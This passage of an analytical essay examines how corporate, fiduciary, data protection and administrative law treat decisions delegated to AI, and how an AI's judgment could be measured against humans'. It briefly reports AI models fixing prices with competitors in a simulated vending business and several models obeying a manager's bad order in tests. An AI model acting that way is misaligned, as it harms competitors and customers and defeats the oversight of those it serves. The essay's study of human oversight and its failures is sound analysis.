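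Directors also have a duty to oversee the company. *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* recounts that in the *Caremark* case, a Delaware court held that only "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" would show the bad faith needed for liability. Directors are most at risk if they set up no reporting system or knowingly ignore the one they have. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a case proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people.

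A board that let an AI run a dangerous plant and never received a report on its errors could face a similar claim. But courts have mostly applied this duty to safety and legal compliance, not to poor strategy. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*, found that no Delaware court had decided such a claim about AI by mid-May.

### Whether following an AI is safer than deciding alone

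For a Delaware director, following an AI adds little legal protection, because deciding without one is already fairly safe. Courts there do not second-guess a business decision if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal interest in it. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases between 1980 and 2005 in which outside directors of American public companies paid damages or settlements out of their own pockets. Directors who fear blame are probably more worried about their reputations and board seats than about paying damages.

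An AI's analysis can help show that directors informed themselves, especially on a technical matter such as a valuation. But consulting an AI also leaves a record, which makes the exchange much easier to prove than a conversation with a colleague. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Enters the Chat Following CEO's Bot Debacle* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which a chief executive used ChatGPT to plan how to take control of a subsidiary. The court treated the sessions as evidence that the company's stated reasons for firing the subsidiary's executives were a pretext.

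A record of an AI's advice could hurt a director who overruled it, because shareholders suing over a failed deal would quote its warning. But directors do not have to follow advice, and a written reason for rejecting it is good evidence that they considered it. Directors are probably safer if they consult an AI and record why they agreed or disagreed than if they ignore it or approve everything it proposes.

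### Whether failing to consult AI could become a breach

Directors of Delaware companies must inform themselves of all material information reasonably available to them. If an AI can read an acquisition target's 10,000 contracts overnight, the contents of those contracts become reasonably available, and a board that skipped them would have a weaker excuse than it would have had ten years ago.

The court in *Van Gorkom* said that directors did not need an outside valuation before selling a company. Boards still began buying formal opinions from banks on whether a merger price was fair, and these soon became routine. AI reviews could spread in the same way, without any court requiring them, because directors don't want to be the only ones without a review.

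A board might defend itself by arguing that other boards do not consult AI either. A similar defence failed in an American shipping case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried suitable radios, but the court held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device.

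A court can see what an AI would have found in a task such as checking a contract for dangerous clauses, but nobody can show that an AI would have made a better decision about whether to buy. A duty to consult AI is therefore likely to arise first for gathering information, and might never extend to following the AI's recommendation.

### Investment advisers and pension trustees

No general US federal rule forbids an investment adviser from letting a model choose a client's investments. In 2017, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates advisers, issued guidance treating automated advisers as subject to the same duties as other advisers. The SEC proposed special rules in 2023 for conflicts of interest created by predictive software, but withdrew them in 2025.

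Investment advisers owe their clients duties of care and loyalty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, as courts and the SEC interpret it. The duty of care requires an adviser to understand a client's goals, give advice that suits them and monitor the account if the adviser has agreed to manage it. An adviser who uses a model with excellent average returns does not satisfy this duty if the model puts a retired client's savings into speculative cryptocurrencies.

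The duty of loyalty bars advisers from putting their own interests ahead of their clients', including through a model's settings. In 2022 Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over its automated portfolios. According to the SEC, Schwab had not told clients that the portfolios' large cash holdings, which earned money for Schwab's bank, would lower their returns in most market conditions. Advisers must also be honest about faults in their models. In 2011 the SEC penalised AXA Rosenberg, an investment firm, for concealing a coding error in its model that had cost clients about $217 million.

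Trustees of private pension plans face stricter rules under a 1974 law known as ERISA. They must act solely in the members' interest and with the care of a prudent person familiar with such matters. A federal appeals court held in *Howard v. Shay* (1996) that a trustee who relies on an expert must:

1. investigate the expert's qualifications
2. give the expert complete and accurate information
3. make sure that relying on the advice is reasonable in the circumstances

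A trustee who approved a model's every trade after five minutes would probably fail the third requirement. The trustee would also be more exposed than the five-minute director, because trustees must restore losses caused by their breaches and a plan cannot excuse them from this. Trustees can avoid most responsibility for individual investments by properly appointing a professional manager. The manager must be a bank, insurer or registered adviser, so buying software is not enough, although the manager can use the same software.

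ERISA encourages automated advice in one situation. Since 2006, a firm that earns fees from the investments it recommends has been able to advise plan members through a computer model if an independent expert certifies that the model is unbiased. The law addresses the firm's conflict of interest by having the model tested and doesn't require a human to review each recommendation.

### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company Act

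In June 2026 a Delaware committee proposed letting an AI hold formal authority as well. Its draft bill, written for the Delaware General Assembly as *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company (AIC). An AIC is not a corporation and has no board, so the natural-person rule would stay as it is. These are the main provisions:

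| Section | What it provides |
| --- | --- |
| 8003, 8007 | The trial lasts 30 months, and each company has 24 months to finish its test |
| 81-102, 81-301 | The manager is an AI agent that works without routine human supervision and keeps a signed record of its actions |
| 81-103 | The law presumes that the agent intended its acts, and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would reasonably foresee |
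| 81-203 | The company may have any lawful purpose except banking |
| 81-303 | The owner does not pay the company's debts, with some exceptions |
| 81-401, 81-402 | The company has one owner, called the member, who must keep it adequately capitalised |

The presumption about intent makes it harder for the company to escape liability by arguing that software has no intentions. This would matter if the agent fixed prices with competitors, as some models did in Andon Labs' simulated vending business. But the presumption applies to the agent, not to the member. The member is liable for using the company to commit fraud or a wilful violation of law, or for letting it do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside its stated purpose. A member who set a loose goal and never read the records might avoid liability on all of these grounds.

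Adequate capital means, among other things, that the company's assets exceed its debts plus a minimum amount set by Delaware's Secretary of State. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, the company has $250,000 and no debts, and its agent then causes $5 million of damage. Section 81-303 protects the member from that debt. But section 81-402 requires the member to add money to keep the company adequately capitalised, which would now take about $4.85 million more, and section 81-403 lets creditors enforce this duty. A court would have to decide whether section 81-303 prevails, leaving the victims to share $250,000, or section 81-402 does, leaving the member with hardly any protection. Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities* that the law professor Ann Lipton has also questioned whether the new form would shield its owners.

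The agent's powers are narrower than news reports suggest. Section 81-702 allows only the member to start a lawsuit in the company's name. The draft also limits tests to "counterparties", which it defines as businesses and other organisations, not individuals. Quinn uses Andon Market to introduce the proposal, but under the draft as written, a shop like that apparently could not sell candles to passers-by.

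A large corporation could still use the trial to put a whole line of business under an AI manager. It could form an AIC as a subsidiary to run that business and keep its own board entirely human.

### Supporters, critics and Congress

The case for the bill comes mainly from *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the public-private partnership behind the plan, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee overseeing the trial. They argue that agents can already trade on their own, so a ban would only push the activity offshore, and that a registered company gives victims an entity to sue, funds to claim against and a log to examine.

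This argument is weak where it suggests that victims have nobody to sue today. When a customer sued Air Canada over wrong information from its chatbot, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and held the airline liable. An AIC could weaken such claims by placing a separate company between the victim and the business that profits from the agent.

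Supporters can reply that owners already get this protection from an ordinary limited liability company (LLC), usually without any minimum capital. The bill's principal drafter, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, made the same comparison when speaking to Spotlight Delaware and said the shield was the incentive to take part. However, section 81-303 also blocks some claims that the company was merely the owner's instrument, provided the company had enough capital when the harm occurred. The section's protection therefore depends heavily on the minimum capital the Secretary of State sets, which the draft does not specify.

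Several law professors think the shield goes too far or lacks a good reason. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that David Hoffman called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and that Christopher Bruner saw no overall plan for addressing the harm such companies could cause. But Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thought it would be irresponsible for the state to ignore AI-run companies. Delaware also has a financial interest. Taxes and fees from companies provide about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would bring in more, according to Spotlight Delaware.

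Outsiders might struggle to judge the trial's results. The records participants give the state would be exempt from public disclosure, and although the committee must publish a final report, the draft does not specify most of what the report must contain.

On 26 October James Comer, chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor asking for documents about safety assessments and the industry's involvement. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that Comer warned the investigation could lead to federal limits on state AI initiatives. The governor's office said it was reviewing the letter. Quinn reports that nobody had introduced the bill as of 19 November. Legislators may take it up after they return in January, and it would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

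A bill in Ohio would ban AI from serving as a corporate officer or manager and from owning property, according to Kaste (2026). Its sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, wants to stop people and companies from shifting their culpability to machines.

### Companies with no human members

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued from 2014 onwards that some American states already allowed a company with no humans in it at all. His method has three steps:

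1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person signs an operating agreement that commits the LLC to do whatever a program decides.
3. The person leaves, and the LLC carries on without members.

Many statutes dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a while, so Bayern also suggested using two LLCs that own each other. Matthew Scherer objected that courts probably wouldn't read the statutes this way, since legislators wrote them for businesses with human owners. Lynn LoPucki thought the method could work and was alarmed by it. A company with no people in it cannot be imprisoned, and criminals could use one to hold money and act for them.

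Delaware's draft would block Bayern's method for AICs, because an AIC dissolves when it has no member and one AIC cannot own another. But an ordinary Delaware LLC can be an AIC's member, so somebody could still try the method with that LLC. The draft requires the member to have a human representative, which would make this harder to hide.

### An AI among human directors

Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries* (2024) more modestly proposes that AI systems serve as independent directors alongside a human majority. Heminway's *Bots as Corporate Directors* (2026) explains that Li hopes to reduce some familiar weaknesses of boards, such as directors who are too close to management. The law would have to drop the natural-person rule for these seats, reserve seats for humans, set voting rights and term limits for the AI, and let shareholders take action against it.

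In *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards*, Rhee (2024) imagines AI serving as a full director or officer only once it has self-awareness and agency. Li's proposal for artificial directors requires neither, so it is easier to try.

Li accepts that an AI director could be biased or opaque, or that humans could give its views too much weight, and proposes safeguards such as impartial programmers, varied training data and regular evaluation. These safeguards do less to make the AI independent of management. It has no friendship with the chief executive, but management may choose its vendor and write its instructions, and several models in Ozturk Birim and colleagues' tests went along with a manager's bad order. Li also suggests training the system on past decisions, which could teach it to imitate the boards she wants to improve. A lawsuit against the AI would be worth little unless its vendor or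 an insurer had to pay.

Heminway does not yet recommend an AI director to any board, but asks how different one would be from the public AI tools directors already rely on. One difference is that the minutes would record an AI director's votes, but not the advice a chatbot gave a director in private.

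## What administrative and data protection law requires of human officials

Shareholders can excuse a company's directors from many of their duties, but officials cannot excuse themselves from a statute. The statute usually gives a power to a named office, so who made a decision matters more in public law than in company law. Where the statute leaves officials a choice, they must actually make it, and they often have to give reasons.

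A properly signed decision can still break the last of these rules, as one did in the 1970 British case *Lavender v Minister of Housing*. The housing minister refused a company permission to dig gravel on good farmland, following a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The High Court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made a decision that Parliament had given to the housing minister. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the housing minister had kept formal authority but given away real authority. An official who always follows an AI's recommendations is in much the same position.

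### When a score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented to it.

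*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, made it harder for organisations to get around the word "solely" by having a person approve whatever the computer produces. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not tell her which factors went into her score or how it weighted them, and said that it only supplied information while lenders made the decisions.

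The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew "strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank would not have known how SCHUFA calculated the score. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it.

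The same reasoning should cover a benefits office whose staff nearly always follow a fraud score. It is less clear whether it would still apply if they rejected one recommendation in ten, because the court did not say how much reliance is too much.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note on a compromise text from April, restored the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use, so a bank could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their negotiating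 position in October, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. Until the member states and Parliament agree on a final text, the existing Article 22 applies.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that supervisors can understand a system's limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, examining asylum applications and helping judges apply the law.

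These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Article 22 applies in the meantime.

Even then, the Act will not require a supervisor to spend any minimum time on a case. It also exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, provided they don't profile individuals. A model that summarises the evidence for an official might qualify, although an omission from the summary could determine the outcome of the case.

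### Discretion in Germany

German law bars the full automation of administrative decisions that require something close to judgment as defined here. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows a fully automated administrative act only if a law authorises it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion means the authority may choose what to do once the legal conditions are met, such as whether to close a restaurant that broke hygiene rules. A margin of assessment is leeway in applying a vague standard, as when examiners grade an essay.

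A computer may therefore calculate a fee from a fixed table, but it may not decide alone whether to close the restaurant, however good its decisions are. Tax and social security law have their own provisions on automation. Section 35a's main weakness is that it covers only full automation, so it no longer applies once an official approves the computer's proposal. The approval must then satisfy the older rule that officials really exercise their discretion, which courts find harder to check.

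### An unread letter in Australia

Australian judges have disagreed about whether a decision needs a human mind. Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template and sent the letter it produced without reading it. The letter said the office would accept A$839,115.43 and described this as a payout figure that included interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid that amount, but the tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest.

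In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The official had reached no conclusion about the interest, so the letter was not a decision. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers already make decisions without human thought. He also thought that letting agencies disown letters that looked like decisions would undermine administrative law. Australia's High Court refused to hear an appeal (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

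Requiring a human mind did not protect the citizen here, since the ruling let the agency go back on a generous letter because nobody had thought about it. The requirement is also easy to meet, because an official who reads an AI's recommendation for a minute and agrees has reached a conclusion. Legislators can also drop the requirement. Kerr pointed to an Australian law on business names under which a computer's decision counts as the agency's own.

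### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. The new rules, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, took full effect on 5 February 2026. They treat a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Such decisions are now generally lawful, as long as the organisation tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

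Tighter limits still apply to sensitive information such as health data. A ministry that wanted to automate decisions on disability benefits would normally need either the claimant's explicit consent or both a legal basis and a substantial public interest.

An official who approves 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. The Act does not specify whether that allows meaningful human involvement, though anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. Ministers can settle the question by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and could in principle declare that a quick check is enough. The test is already looser for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process included no "opportunity" for a human to accept, reject or influence them, so an official who could have intervened but never looked would apparently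 satisfy the test.

### Outsiders and reasons in the United States

In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a U.S. federal appeals court ruled that an agency may not delegate its statutory power to an outside body unless Congress has clearly allowed it. The agency may still take outside advice if it makes the final decision.

The Supreme Court was fairly lenient about delegation to a private company in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The company calculates the figures used to set the charges that fund a telephone and internet subsidy, and its figures take effect if the Federal Communications Commission does nothing for 14 days. Critics said the commission merely rubber-stamped them. The court upheld the arrangement because the company was subordinate to the commission, which could reject its figures. By analogy, an agency that could reject a model's proposals would probably retain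 its decision-making power in law, even if it rarely rejected any. An agency could also argue that software run by its own staff is a tool rather than an outside party.

The official with the power to decide must also consider the matter. The Supreme Court held in *Morgan v. United States* (1936) that "the one who decides must hear", although staff may sift the evidence first. But when the same dispute returned in 1941, the court said that nobody should have questioned the agriculture secretary about how he had reached his decision. A challenger therefore normally needs strong evidence of bad faith to ask whether an official fulfilled this duty.

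Agencies have to give reasons for their decisions, and courts judge each decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the repeal of a car safety rule because the agency had not considered simply requiring airbags.

Federal guidance adds some duties for AI. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, classifies a use of AI as "high-impact" if the output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety, with or without human oversight. Agencies must test such systems, train their operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the memorandum gives citizens no right to sue.

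### A regulation that a model drafts and an official signs

The US Department of Transportation's plan to draft safety regulations with Gemini could meet nearly all of these requirements. The official with authority would still sign the rule, and a model can help the department answer public comments and explain the final version. A court would strike the rule down if the explanation relied on an invented study or ignored an obvious alternative, whether a human or a model made the mistake.

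An official who signed a decision without reading it would arguably breach the duty in the first *Morgan* case, but after the second case a challenger would struggle to prove the breach. Leaked notes or saved prompts might help. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected a plan to ask about citizenship in the census, after internal documents showed that the government's stated reason was contrived.

European and British rules on automated decisions would hardly apply to such a regulation. Article 22 and its British replacement protect identifiable people from decisions about them as individuals. Section 35a covers administrative acts, which settle individual cases, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not mention drafting regulations. Someone refused a €5,000 bank loan because of a score can invoke Article 22, but the 20,000 people in the earlier hospital example could not if an AI chose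 which hospital to close.

Courts have an old justification for treating general rules differently from individual decisions. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the US Supreme Court held that Denver's property owners had no right to individual hearings before Colorado raised all their valuations by 40%. A government cannot hear everyone a general rule affects, and the court thought their protection lay in "their power, immediate or remote, over those who make the rule". That protection weakens if officials whom voters can remove no longer choose the rule.

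A few duties do apply to policy. British public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality between groups, and they cannot delegate this duty. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached it by using facial recognition without checking whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force could not simply rely on the vendor. A ministry that let a model rank hospitals for closure would have the same duty, but it could meet it by testing the model for bias, and would not have to show that a minister had worked out the ranking independently.

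### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

All these rules are based on the assumption that a person who reviews a computer's output will correct its errors. Ben Green tested that assumption against earlier research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. He also thought that the promise of human oversight makes governments more willing to adopt faulty systems, because oversight seems to make up for the faults. He proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use a system.

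Later studies mostly support him. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that did not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the other 10% did better. The comparison covers only whether defendants later missed court or were arrested again, and judges may legitimately consider other things.

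People sometimes catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child welfare hotline where a technical fault gave staff some wrong risk scores, and found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. The staff could see other information about the family, which probably helped. Deference may not be specific to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found that 1,345 Dutch civil servants were no more inclined to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert.

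A low rate of corrections does not prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping. Polish job centres once used a computer to sort unemployed people into three categories, and clerks changed its choice in fewer than one case in 100, the Panoptykon Foundation reported. If clerks correctly changed six choices in every 1,000, they caught every mistake if the computer made only six, but missed 44 if it made 50. An agency can test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting known errors, as Anthropic did with its paid testers and as airports do by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. None of the laws discussed here expressly requires such tests.

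### Judgment or signature

The argument for reading these laws as requiring human judgment is that they would otherwise achieve very little. If a signature were enough, an agency could hire one clerk to approve a thousand outputs a day, and neither Article 22 nor the word "meaningful" in British law would rule anything out. Courts have also looked beyond who signed a decision when they had evidence of how it was made. In *Lavender*, the housing minister had signed the refusal, and in the SCHUFA case, banks formally made the lending decisions.

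On the other reading, the law mainly requires that somebody answer for each decision, and a signature meets that requirement. Officials have long signed work they did not write. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), England's Court of Appeal accepted that civil servants could use a minister's powers, since no minister could attend to every matter and the minister still answered to Parliament. A signature can even cure a defect in a decision after it is made. In 2020 an American appeals court upheld a tobacco rule that a career official may have had no power to issue, because the head of the agency had later ratified it.

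The civil servants in *Carltona* were public officials with their own duties and careers, so the case gives weaker support to an official who signs what a model wrote. The laws require human judgment in decisions about one person, though they give agencies little reason to check that anyone exercised it. For general policy, they require in practice an authorised signature and reasons that survive a challenge.

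Both requirements apply whether or not the AI makes better decisions than the official. A German authority may not leave a discretionary decision entirely to an AI system, however good the system is. An American department may issue a rule produced by a mediocre system if the explanation is adequate and the right person signs it. The law therefore does little to stop governments from using AI before it is better than their staff, especially for making policy.

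## What would count as a track record of good judgment

The law rarely requires evidence that an AI system decides better than the person it replaces, so a board or ministry that wants to know must find out for itself. The natural evidence is a track record, a series of decisions recorded before their outcomes were known and then scored against them by a fixed rule. A bank can build one for loan approvals within a few years. For acquisitions and other strategic decisions, building a human track record would usually take longer than a career, and AI removes only some of the obstacles.

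### Counting decisions

Suppose an executive makes yes-or-no decisions that a coin would get right half the time, and she is right 55% of the time. If d is her lead over the coin (here 0.05) and the decisions are independent, the number it takes to show that she has skill is roughly:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.25 / d²

The 1.645 limits a guesser's chance of passing the test to 5%. The 0.842 gives a skilled executive an 80% chance of passing, and 0.25 is the variance of a fifty-fifty result. The executive would need about 618 decisions, which would take 62 years at ten a year.

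| True success rate | Decisions needed | Years at ten a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52% | 3,864 | 386 |
| 55% | 618 | 62 |
| 60% | 155 | 16 |
| 70% | 39 | 4 |

Investors have the same problem. Suppose a fund beats its index by an average of 5 percentage points a year, and this yearly lead has a standard deviation of 10 points. Statisticians usually want an average to be at least twice its standard error, or a t-statistic of 2. After T years the fund's t-statistic is about 0.5 × √T, so it takes 16 years to reach 2. Even then, half of all managers this good would fall short through bad luck, and it takes about 32 years before such a manager has an 80% chance of reaching 2. Using daily prices hardly helps, because the precision of an average return depends on the length of the record.

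### One model in a thousand firms

No executive can make 618 acquisitions, but an AI system could, because one model can make decisions for thousands of firms at once. If 1,000 firms each used the same model to decide on one acquisition this year, there would be more than enough decisions to detect a 55% success rate. The results would still take several years, but they would arrive together.

This works only if the model's mistakes are unrelated. If any two of its errors have a correlation of ρ, then n decisions are worth only as many independent ones as this:

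effective sample = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, 1,000 decisions provide about as much evidence as 20 independent ones. So would a million, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ. Twenty independent decisions are enough to identify a model that is right about three-quarters of the time, but not one that is right 55% of the time. Getting the equivalent of 618 independent decisions would require ρ to be below about 0.0016, however many firms were included.

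A correlation as small as 0.05 could easily arise. For example, the model might assume in every valuation that interest rates will stay low. If they do, most of the 1,000 deals will look good, and if they jump, many will fail together. Either way, the firms will mostly have tested that one forecast.

Forecasters already share mistakes of this kind. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Averaging more of their forecasts would not have helped much, because they erred in the same direction.

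### Old models and rejected deals

Developers replace models within months, but an acquisition takes years to judge, so by the time a model has a record, the vendor will be selling its successor. Testing the successor on the old cases risks look-ahead leakage, because its training data may include the outcomes. Keeping the old model means giving up any improvement. Conditions also change, so a record from a decade of cheap credit may be a poor guide to a model's judgment when credit is expensive.

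Nobody learns how rejected options would have turned out, so an AI can have a respectable success rate and still choose worse than chance without anyone knowing. Suppose it considers 100 possible acquisitions and recommends 20, of which 12 succeed, a success rate of 60%. If 52 of the 80 rejected deals would also have succeeded, picking at random would have given an expected success rate of 64%.

### Forecasting tournaments

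Some of these problems disappear if an AI makes forecasts instead of decisions. Tournament organisers ask hundreds of questions about events in the coming weeks or months, so a model cannot have read the answers. They often use the Brier score, which is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

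The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Earlier in 2026, the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that the superforecasters' score was better by 0.017. A forecaster would lose that much by missing the true probability by 13 percentage points on every question. The institute projected that AI would catch up in November.

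By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines several models' forecasts. It also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and many of those questions concern one-off events. AI had caught up earlier on questions about data series such as share prices, where looking up past figures helps a lot.

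Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with a statistical extrapolation. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a different problem, which is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price along with each market question. Copying that price would have outscored 442 of the 527 forecasters it had tested by August, and none clearly beat the price after allowing for the number of tests. A good score on these questions, including the superforecasters' score, may therefore mainly show an ability to recognize when to leave the crowd's estimate unchanged.

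The forecasting platform Metaculus has professionals and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time, so neither group has the advantage of forecasting later. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in the latest season, ten professionals finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, which is statistically a tie (p = 0.935). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The spring 2026 result was also close, and Metaculus's 95% range ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots.

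Adding more bots made the team worse. All 274 bots together finished 12 points behind the professionals, so a company can't count on improving its forecasts by buying access to more models. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. However, de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August a bot was leading Metaculus's separate summer cup and AI agents held half of the top ten places. He works with an AI forecasting company, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best humans.

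These results are good evidence that AI meets the better-than-human requirement for most forecasting, since few organisations employ anyone as good as a superforecaster. They are weaker evidence about decisions, which depend on conditional forecasts. A board considering an acquisition wants to know what will happen if it buys the company and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The people he spoke to at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

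Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a board. Companies tend to make acquisitions when business is going well, so high profits may follow an acquisition that added nothing. The board needs to know what the purchase itself would cause. The institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, to test whether models can predict the effects of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one choice and compare the results, which no company can do with its own past. However, a model that predicts the effects of decisions well in *Freeciv* may not do so in the pharmaceutical industry.

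### Advice in a sealed envelope

An organisation can also collect evidence from its own decisions. Before each one, an AI receives the same papers as the board and records a recommendation. It also gives probabilities for events whose outcome the organisation will learn whatever it decides, such as whether a regulator will approve a rival's product. The exercise costs little, and a bad recommendation does no harm because the directors see none of the AI's output until they have voted.

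The resulting record contains less information than its length suggests. If the AI and the board agree on 80 of 100 proposals, only the other 20 can show which of them chooses better. Suppose the board made ten of those 20 deals against the AI's advice and turned down ten that the AI recommended. The company will learn how the deals it made turned out, but it will never learn how the rejected ones would have turned out.

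The research group Epoch AI has tested AI models on its staff's everyday work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models on tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects, using the standards the group applies to staff. The best models scored 65% on average. Hong (2026) soon repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard for an employee. Strategy is harder to grade than this kind of work, because Epoch AI's staff can recognise a good research plan when they see one, while directors often cannot agree on whether a strategy was good even after it has run its course.

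### Letting chance choose who decides

Random assignment can show whether an AI decides better on average than the usual manager, even though nobody sees how any one decision would have gone the other way. A company that faces many comparable decisions can toss a coin each time to choose which of them decides, then compare average results. With enough decisions, the two groups would have done about equally well under the same decision-maker. Shared shocks such as a recession affect both groups, which removes much of their effect from the comparison.

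Detecting a difference between a 50% success rate for managers and 55% for the AI still takes about 1,230 decisions in each group, or 2,460 in total. A company can avoid most of these by combining random assignment with sealed advice, because random assignment only changes what the company does when the AI and the manager disagree. If they disagree on one decision in five, a 5-point difference overall means a 25-point difference among the disagreements. Detecting that takes only about 94 disagreements, which the company would get from 470 decisions.

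A company could do this with store locations or small grants, but not with a merger that will decide its future. Managers who know they are competing with a machine may also work harder than usual, in which case the comparison would understate what the company would normally gain by replacing them.

### Problems with a hidden answer

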